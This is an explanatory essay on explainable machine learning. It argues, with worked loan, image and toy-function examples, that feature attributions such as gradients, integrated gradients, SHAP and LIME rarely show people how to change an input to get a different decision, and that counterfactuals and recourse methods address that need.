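# Why feature attributions and local surrogate models rarely tell users how to change an input, and what can

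## What a person needs to know to change a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. Its most common tools deal with one output at a time. A feature attribution gives each input feature a numerical score for its part in that output. A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates a complex model near one input. People read its coefficients as the same kind of score. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found that feature attribution was by far the most popular technique in use.

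People affected by a model's output often want to know what realistic change, within their power, would alter it. A refused borrower wants to get the loan, and someone whose portrait a website keeps rejecting wants a portrait that passes. Feature attributions rarely identify such a change reliably, even though they show which parts of the input mattered.

### One applicant and one photograph

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, made up of features x₁ to x_d, and returns an output f(x). In a credit model, the features are facts such as monthly income, debts and length of credit history. In a photograph they are the brightness values of the pixels, and in a text they are usually the words. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which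 the decision switches from one class to another. For a model with two features, the boundary is a line on a chart that separates approved applicants from refused ones. An image classifier with thousands of pixels also has a decision boundary, but it has too many dimensions to draw.

*Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a loan applicant whom a model has turned down. An attribution might show that income and credit contributed most to the refusal. A different kind of explanation would show what change could get the application approved, such as an increase in the applicant's monthly income from $5,000 to $7,000.

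The photograph comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies. They chose the pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf, and their local surrogate method, LIME, showed that the snow was the reason.

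A person can ask which features mattered to a model's output, or what change to the input would alter it. In everyday speech, "why was I refused?" can mean either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the user of an attribution to be asking which features mattered, and by how much. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, draw on a finding from social science that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", so they read a loan applicant's question as a request for the profile that would have got the loan.

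### Counterfactuals and recourse

A counterfactual is an altered version of the input for which the model gives a specified different output. One example is the applicant on $7,000. Another is the husky photo with only the ground changed to dark, if the classifier follows the pattern that Ribeiro and colleagues observed. Procedures that search for counterfactuals sometimes return inputs that don't produce the specified output, so researchers call a counterfactual valid when it does.

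Validity is a weak requirement. Greying out the bottom third of the husky picture might well produce "husky", but a camera wouldn't take such a picture. A changed input is plausible if it looks like one that could occur in the data. Yang and colleagues' definition requires the changed input to have at least a minimum probability under the distribution that the data came from. A change is actionable if the affected person could carry it out. The dog's owner can take another photograph somewhere else, but a researcher who has only an archive print cannot.

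A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the United States denies a visa for a conference. Students from other countries with the same field and academic record may well get visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student can't act on it. Conversely, a person can take a series of feasible steps and end up with a combination of features so unusual that the model can't make a confident prediction.

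Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing their own features. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) introduced the term to machine learning and defines it for a fixed model, so only changes to the person's features can change the decision. Some people have no recourse. A true counterfactual does not by itself give a person recourse, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) shows with a student who fails a multiple-choice exam after answering five of ten questions correctly. It is true that the student would have passed with answer A to question 3 and answer B to question 6, but this is of little use for next week's resit, for which the student would do better to revise derivatives and integrals.

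### Where the methods came from

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture of the pixels that scored highest. Each pixel's score came from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel changes. They credited a similar technique from 2010. They already described the highest-scoring pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most, but they kept only the size of each gradient, dropped its sign, and used the maps to locate the object in the picture. LIME followed in 2016. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a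 rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Both methods score features against a baseline, a reference input or set of inputs that is compared with the input being explained. Also in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactuals to the people whom automated decisions affect. They argued that explanations could help a person act as well as understand. They observed that machine-learning researchers had until then cared mostly about debugging and about showing programmers which features were important.

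Feature attributions and local surrogates were proposed mainly for purposes other than telling people how to change an input. Sundararajan and colleagues say attribution can help debug a network, extract rules from it, and show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people to know when to distrust a model. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from a bad classifier of wolves and huskies, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small and the flaw was glaring, but knowing which region mattered was enough for that purpose, because the students didn't need to change any predictions.

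In another test of LIME, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. An engineer who learns this can delete the words from the training data and retrain the model, but the writer of a post can't.

Engineers are also the main audience for attributions in practice. Bhatt and colleagues tabulate eight deployments of explanation methods, six of them attributions, and the readers are loan officers, risk analysts, content moderators and engineers, not borrowers or patients. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders, cites earlier work reporting that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development. The textbook *Trustworthy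 Machine Learning* (2023) warns that even in debugging, attribution does not guarantee success, and its authors had yet to see explanations used successfully for that purpose. Still, a method that does not help a refused applicant can be useful to the bank's engineers.

### What usable guidance has to contain

Someone who wants to change an output needs to know five things:

1. which features to change
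2. in which direction to change each of them
3. by how much
4. which changes have to happen together
5. whether the person can make them

An attribution supplies at most the first of these and a hint of the second. For example, suppose the bank's model gives two points for every $1,000 of monthly income and one point for every year of credit history, and approves anyone with at least 16 points. The applicant earns $5,000 a month and has two years of history, which makes 12 points. Either a raise of $2,000 a month or four more years of credit history would be enough for approval.

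Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. If the average applicant earns $6,000 and has 12 years of history, income's SHAP value is −2 and credit history's is −10. These values correctly divide up the 12 points by which this applicant scores below an average one, and history accounts for most of the gap. But an applicant who took the larger number as advice would work on credit history, the change that takes four years.

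The attribution doesn't show how much a feature must change, because the threshold isn't used to calculate it. If the bank approved at 13 points, a raise of $500 would be enough; at 20 points, it would take $4,000. The score's attributions are −2 and −10 in both cases. Raising a feature to its baseline may not be enough either. At the average income of $6,000, the applicant would have 14 points and still not get the loan.

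The sign of a SHAP value can mislead too. A second applicant with the same two years of history and an income of $6,500 a month has 15 points and is also refused. This income is above average, so its SHAP value is +1, and a reader would count it in the applicant's favour and look elsewhere for something to change. But an extra $500 a month would be enough to get the loan.

Images raise the same difficulty. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes a hypothetical website that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the person is slightly darker than the background, the user needs to lighten the background or darken the person, and if the person is slightly lighter, the user needs to do the opposite. An attribution map with signs can show which change is needed, and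 the paper's map does this by using one colour for "lighten" and another for "darken". A map that shows only magnitudes could look the same in both cases.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares SHAP with counterfactuals in three case studies and finds that a feature with a large weight for a model's score may have no effect on the decision. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) matched types of explanation to the questions that users ask. They assigned attributions and saliency maps only to "why" questions. For questions about how an input could get a different prediction, they chose counterfactuals and methods that show how the output changes as a feature varies. Ustun and colleagues write that methods that explain predictions produce no useful information about recourse.

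They instead offer a list called a flipset, in which each line is a complete change that would reverse the decision. Their hypothetical borrower could go from five credit cards to three, cut current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. Opening only one of those accounts might not be enough for approval, and a separate score for each account can't show this.

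Changes to features also need to be considered together because, outside the model, changing one feature often changes others. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to some variables while all the others stay constant. But in Beretta's example, someone who changes jobs will probably see their salary change too, with no further effort. A person who acts on one feature may therefore overshoot the decision boundary, or fall short because another feature has moved in the wrong direction. Wachter and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested computing changes in income jointly with changes in career.

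Whether a person can make the change depends on facts that neither the model nor the attribution contains. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those they can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which moves when they pay their debts on time, and those that never change, such as birthplace. Many features also have conditions. Age only goes up, and a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. The effort needed to follow the same advice also varies from person to person. Beretta compares two borrowers who each learn that they need another $700 a month, one earning $8,000 and the other $1,200.

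## What gradients and integrated gradients measure

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

For the bank's model in the previous section, the gradient is 2 for monthly income in thousands of dollars and 1 for years of credit history. These numbers depend on the units. If the bank recorded income in dollars, the gradient for income would be 0.002, and credit history would appear to matter 500 times as much as income.

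In a linear model like this one, the slope is the same everywhere, so it predicts the effect of large changes as well as small ones. In a deep network, the slope can change after a tiny change to the input. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added noise to a photograph in small steps, ending with a copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The network classified every image correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. This may be why plain gradient maps look speckled.

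Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with different random noise ε of standard deviation σ:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ) / ∂xᵢ

The SmoothGrad paper reports that, judged by eye, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and averaging gradients over more than 50 noisy copies changed little. Sarpong and Commey show that this average estimates the exact gradient of the model's output after it has been blurred over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad therefore still describes an infinitesimal step, but on a smoother model.

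The identity does not hold for an average of absolute values, which also discards the direction of each change. Smilkov and colleagues still got clearer attribution maps from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest the reason is that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. The sign therefore gets in the way of finding the ball, but a user who wants to edit the picture needs it to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel, as with the rejected portrait.

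### From a slope to a share of the output

A gradient can be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Once an input contains enough of some kind of evidence, more of it may make no difference, and the output goes flat. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with it by collecting slopes along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the input x. The method averages each feature's slope along the path and multiplies the average by the distance between that feature's baseline value and its actual value:

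IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

The resulting scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Over each short stretch of the path, each feature changes the output by its slope times its movement. Adding these changes across all features and stretches gives the total change in output, and each feature's score is its part of that total. Developers can use completeness to check their calculation. If the scores add up to something far from f(x) − f(x′), they need to compute gradients at more points along the path.

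According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A score of +0.3 means the feature accounts for a rise of 0.3 in the output between the baseline and the input. It doesn't mean that moving the feature further from the baseline would raise the output again.

The scores sometimes point to a useful change. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, and until that feature reaches 3, raising it is the only way to raise the output. A method that averages over the orders in which features could be added, as SHAP does, gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat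 subjective, but the integrated gradients answer is better for a person who wants a higher output.

### Two worked examples

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the integrated gradient is 1, which correctly attributes the whole output to x.

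Someone at x = 2 who wants a lower output has to reduce x below 1 before anything changes. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, which makes x look irrelevant. The integrated gradient is 1, which shows that x matters, but it would also be 1 at x = 1.01 or x = 50, so it doesn't show whether the person is at the edge of the flat region or far inside it. SmoothGrad does little better here. With a noise level of 0.4, it gives a slope of about 0.006, because very few noisy copies of the input land below 1.

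The second function, f(x) = 4x(1 − x), rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. At x = 0.8 the output is 0.64. With a baseline of 0 and only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be +0.64. A reader who took the plus sign as advice to raise x might go to 0.9, where the output is only 0.36.

The gradient at x = 0.8 is −2.4, which correctly shows that x should go down, but not how far. If the slope stayed the same, lowering x by 0.6 would add 1.44 to the output. It would actually add nothing, because f(0.2) and f(0.8) are both 0.64. Integrated gradients average the gradient along the path from 0 to 0.8. That path includes the best value, 0.5, but the average doesn't show where it is.

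A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal step from the person's current input, and an integrated gradient divides up the difference between the model's output at that input and at a baseline. Neither describes the effect of a finite change the person might make. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends well beyond such toy functions.

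The two kinds of score can differ widely in a trained network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a chaotic system with three variables and known equations, then compared plain gradients with several attribution methods. Gradients were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02) with the family of methods based on gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Ignoring signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, the game-theoretic shares behind SHAP, formed a third group. The researchers also applied each group's formula to the known equations to calculate reference scores. Each group agreed best with its own reference, so the disagreement came mainly from the definitions and not from errors in the network.

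### How the baseline changes the answer

In the hump example, the attribution at x = 0.8 is +0.64 with a baseline of 0, 0 with a baseline of 0.2, and −0.36 with a baseline of 0.5. A baseline of 1 also gives +0.64, even though x falls to reach 0.8 from 1 and rises to reach it from 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. They suggest black for images, though they accept that pure noise would also qualify. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real text. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution even if they matter to the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues point out the same effect when a method multiplies gradients by pixel values. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background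 can never highlight the ball.

The choice of baseline has a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for integrated gradients with three baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures. On DiffID, a test of how well a map ranks the pixels that affect the output, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

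Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show what such a difference means. They trained a network to estimate the underlying global mean temperature from a simulated map of one year's temperatures. For 2022 the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained this one estimate with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Total to divide up | Regions that stood out |
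|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

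The deep tropics explain why the estimate is 15.4°C rather than 0°C, but little of the warming since the nineteenth century. Mamalakis and colleagues see this dependence on the baseline as an advantage, because a scientist can choose one that suits the question.

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over many, an approach that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, but an average can mislead too. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) used Shapley values to explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. Averaged over the data, the hour of day contributed only 3 bicycles, because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. Yet it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single baselines.

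### The case for choosing a contrast

Merrick and Taly defend attributions as answers to the question "why P rather than Q?" If grading software gives an essay a B+, the sensible comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays. They argue that the person asking should choose the reference deliberately.

They tested this on a loan model that had rejected a high-income borrower with a default score of 0.28. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00 when compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14. The attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when compared with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05. A reader who saw only the first comparison would have dismissed three features that did separate this borrower from accepted applicants. The choice of reference mattered here, although Mamalakis and colleagues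 suggest that a classifier needs only one uninformative baseline because its classes already supply the contrast.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) propose a further refinement for loans, giving the baseline the same age as the applicant. Age then gets a score of zero, and the attribution falls only on features the applicant can change, such as having a high-school diploma. They concede that somebody must choose the baseline and interpret the result with it in mind.

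This is a good reply to the objection that baselines are arbitrary, and a well-chosen contrast makes an attribution more relevant to a refused borrower. But the scores still don't depend on the approval threshold, so the borrower can't tell from the largest score, 0.11 for the number of recently opened accounts, how many fewer would have been enough. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also notes that there may be no input whose output equals the average. A counterfactual can serve as the baseline instead, as *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes for medical models, but then someone must find the change before computing the attribution.

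### Adding a constant to the data

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment that raised doubts about whether attributions described the model at all. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The second network had the same weights as the first and gave the same output for every digit.

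Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changed, while plain gradients and integrated gradients with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, stayed the same. Kindermans and colleagues next added a chequered pattern to every image, again compensating for it inside the network, and this time the attributions with the black baseline changed too. Finally, they designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. SmoothGrad didn't prevent these changes, because it behaves like whatever method it averages.

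Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients are affine scale invariant, meaning that the attributions stay the same if you shift and rescale the data and the baseline together and adjust the model to match. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The baseline has to be converted too, since 0°F is about −18°C.

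In the digit experiment, zero represented black for the first network and white for the second, so the two integrated gradients maps used different baseline images. After the chequered shift, the old black image became the chequered pattern itself, and using that pattern as the baseline would have restored the original map. The experiment therefore revealed a change of baseline that was easy to miss. Gradient times input cannot be corrected this way, because its reference is always zero.

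Such changes still happen in routine work. Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising data as a partial remedy, and it does cancel a constant shift. But Higgs and colleagues point out that it also changes what zero means. In their raw data, zero was a state that the system never visits, and after normalisation it was the average state. Two analysts who apply gradient times input to equivalent networks, one using raw data and the other normalised data, can therefore get different scores even though neither chose a baseline.

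## How local surrogate models are fitted and where they mislead

Computing a gradient requires access to a model's internals, and some models have no useful gradient. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees, so its output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Local surrogates need only the model's outputs. LIME, the best-known method, alters the input many times, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a simple model to the results.

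### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, each of which can be on or off. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels called superpixels. LIME then takes five steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
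3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It picks a small number of parts, K, and fits a linear model to the weighted outputs.
5. It reports the linear model's coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of parts that are on or off. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's output is from the model's. Ω penalises complexity, and in LIME it is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K parts, which keeps the list short. The weight is

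π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. The width therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood that the surrogate has to imitate.

LIME's software treats tables differently, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data, then builds each sample by drawing a random bin for every feature and a random value within that bin. A feature counts as "on" if its sampled value falls in the same bin as the applicant's value. Each coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as an income between $4,000 and $5,500. Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if one's income is a dollar below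 the next bin.

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the surrogate's coefficient for a feature is exactly the feature's true weight multiplied by the average difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the means of the other bins. Suppose the bank that gives two points per $1,000 of monthly income uses five bins, with means of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. For an applicant in the middle bin, the differences cancel out and the coefficient for income is zero, although a raise would add as many points to their score as to anyone else's. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

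The default kernel width for tables is 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. At that width, a sample that differs from the applicant in every bin still gets 41% of the weight of one that matches in every bin. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that such a neighbourhood isn't truly local. Some researchers set a much smaller width by hand; *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 0.1, with only 200 samples per explanation.

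### SHAP as an average and as a regression

SHAP begins with a different question: how much does the output change when the model learns one more of the applicant's features? Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the baseline data. Adding feature i changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of this change depends on which features are already in S, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the features could arrive:

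φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i.

Averaging hides the effects of combinations. Suppose a model gives six points to anyone who has both a savings account and a retirement account, and nothing for one alone. An applicant has neither, and the baseline is an applicant with both. Removing the first account from the baseline lowers the score by six points, and removing the second changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each account gets a Shapley value of −3. A reader would expect opening one account to add three points, but it would add none, and opening both would add six. A linear surrogate has the same weakness because it lacks a term for the combination. Fitted with equal weights to the four possible cases, it also gives three points per account.

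An exact calculation needs up to 2^d sets of features. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's gives the same values if each copy z, with |z| features switched on, has the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features out of d. They called this method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off. Sarpong and Commey explain that these two cases become fixed conditions. The surrogate has to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant's input, which guarantees completeness.

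These weights don't measure closeness to the applicant. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine of the applicant's values and a copy that keeps only one both have a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.001. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show one consequence using a model that switches between two linear formulas depending on the sign of another feature. A lending equivalent would be a bank that scores employees on salary and self-employed people on turnover. SHAP can attribute part of an employee's score to turnover, because some of the sets leave employment status free to vary and so bring in the formula for self-employed people. Amoukou and Brunel found the same fault in LIME.

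Completeness does not guarantee that individual scores are stable. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the sums were correct to within 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in all 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations, but the method forces them to be correct, so they are not evidence of stability.

### Following the line to the decision boundary

Extending a linear surrogate to the approval threshold can misstate how far an applicant has to go. For example, a bank might use a logistic model, which converts a score s into a probability of approval p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and approve applicants at 0.5. An applicant with a score of −4 has a probability of 0.018, and the true distance to approval is four units of score.

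The slope of the curve at −4 is p(1 − p), or about 0.0177. A surrogate fitted to a tiny neighbourhood approximates the tangent line there, which reaches 0.5 after an increase of (0.5 − 0.018)/0.0177, or about 27 units. If each extra $1,000 of monthly income adds one unit, the applicant would conclude that approval requires another $27,000 a month, when $4,000 would be enough.

A wider neighbourhood includes some of the steep part of the curve. The table shows the least-squares line for samples spread evenly on both sides of the applicant.

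| Samples reach | Line's probability at the applicant (true value 0.018) | Slope | Units needed according to the line (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no distance | 0.018 | 0.018 | 27.3 |
| 4 units each way | 0.087 | 0.046 | 9.0 |
| 8 units each way | 0.251 | 0.066 | 3.8 |
| 12 units each way | 0.333 | 0.054 | 3.1 |

Widening the neighbourhood to eight units brings the estimated distance close to the true distance. However, the line then gives this applicant a 25% chance of approval instead of 2%, and it gives the lowest-scoring samples a negative probability. At 12 units, the estimated distance is too short. An applicant who followed it would reach an approval probability of about 28% and be refused again.

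Nobody could pick the right row without already knowing where the boundary is. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that, for models in general, a reasonable kernel width is difficult or impossible to specify if the shape of the decision surface is unknown.

### Flat regions, noise and impossible applicants

A narrow neighbourhood can also produce no explanation. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a random forest trained on wine data. With a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because almost all the weight fell on the original input and the regression had nothing to compare it with. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

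Their remedy, S-LIME, draws samples only near the input instead of sampling everywhere and discounting distant points. On a smooth model, its coefficients approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. On a random forest they still become zero, this time because the forest's output really is constant near the input. If the applicant earns $5,000 and the forest's only relevant split is at $5,500, income has no effect among samples within $300 of the applicant's income, even though a raise of just over $500 could change the decision.

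Even the sign of a coefficient can change between very narrow and very wide neighbourhoods. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this with another model trained on wine data and called it worrying, because a user would think the same feature counts in favour at one width and against at another.

LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same applicant can return different lists, especially when several coefficients are close in size. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. But narrow neighbourhoods need many more samples, and for widths below 1 their guarantee is hard to use with more than about ten features. Some methods at least report the uncertainty in the surrogate's estimates. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), for example, does this with Bayesian regression.

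More samples don't help if the samples are unrealistic. Tabular LIME draws each feature separately, so it can create a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Kernel SHAP can do the same when it treats features as independent, a simplification Lundberg and Lee propose. The training data contains no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs help determine the surrogate's coefficients. Because a surrogate can fit unrealistic samples well, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends checking whether the samples are valid separately from how well the surrogate fits.

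### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that the problem with neighbourhoods is common to eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. All eight approximate the complex model with a linear one, and they differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

Their theorem starts from the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate g in a class G, such as the linear models, could achieve over all inputs:

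d(f, G) = min_g max_x ℓ(f, g, x)

where ℓ is the error at one input. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its error reaches at least d(f, G). The proof is short. By definition, every surrogate in the class has an error that large at some input, so it is enough to build a neighbourhood that contains this input.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where the surrogate fits poorly may be far from any input that matters to the user, and the proof doesn't show that a surrogate is unreliable close to the input it explains. But a refused applicant needs to know about inputs further away. In the logistic example, the tangent is almost perfect at a score of −4, but at a score of 0 it gives a probability of 0.09 when the true value is 0.5.

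Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They set the features that each method ranked lowest to zero or added random noise to them, expecting the network's output to change little if the method was good. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best with noise. A raise from $5,000 to $7,000 is neither kind of change, so these results don't show which method a borrower should use.

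They found another problem with methods that switch features on and off. If "off" means zero, these methods score each feature in a linear model as its weight multiplied by its value. The applicant with $5,000 a month and two years of history would get 10 for income and 2 for history, even though an extra $1,000 a month would add two points and an extra year of history would add one.

### Where a linear surrogate is accurate

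Linear surrogates work where the model is nearly linear. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME gives no weight to features that the model ignores, apart from sampling noise. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and it found over 90% of those words on average. They also warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear near the input, and suggested showing users an estimate of how well the explanation fits the model there.

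The logistic model also illustrates the defence. For an applicant with a score of −0.5, and so a probability of 0.38, the tangent puts the approval threshold 0.52 units away, and the true distance is 0.5. A linear surrogate can therefore give good guidance to people who narrowly miss approval. A surrogate fitted to the score instead of the probability would be right at any distance, but only because this model's score is linear.

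*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes surrogates as most reliable when the model is nearly linear in the neighbourhood and the samples stay near the data. It recommends that analysts report the neighbourhood, how well the surrogate fits and how stable the result is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that a model allows useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

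The fit is often mediocre. For two wines that Gaudel and colleagues examined, LIME accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the model's output. An average can also hide a poor fit near the explained input, where accuracy matters most. In one experiment, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports much worse agreement there than across the whole neighbourhood. Most samples lay farther from the input, where the surrogate did better, and they raised the average.

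Researchers have tried to choose the neighbourhood more carefully. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes OptiLIME, which searches for the neighbourhood width that best balances fit against stability. Shrestha and colleagues sample directly from a ball around the input and replace the straight line with one that can bend. For a random forest on wine data at LIME's default width, these two changes cut the typical error in predicted probability from 0.376 to 0.065, while direct sampling alone cut it to 0.124. But their method then adds up each feature's coefficients across all the pieces of the bending line, so the user doesn't see where the slope changes.

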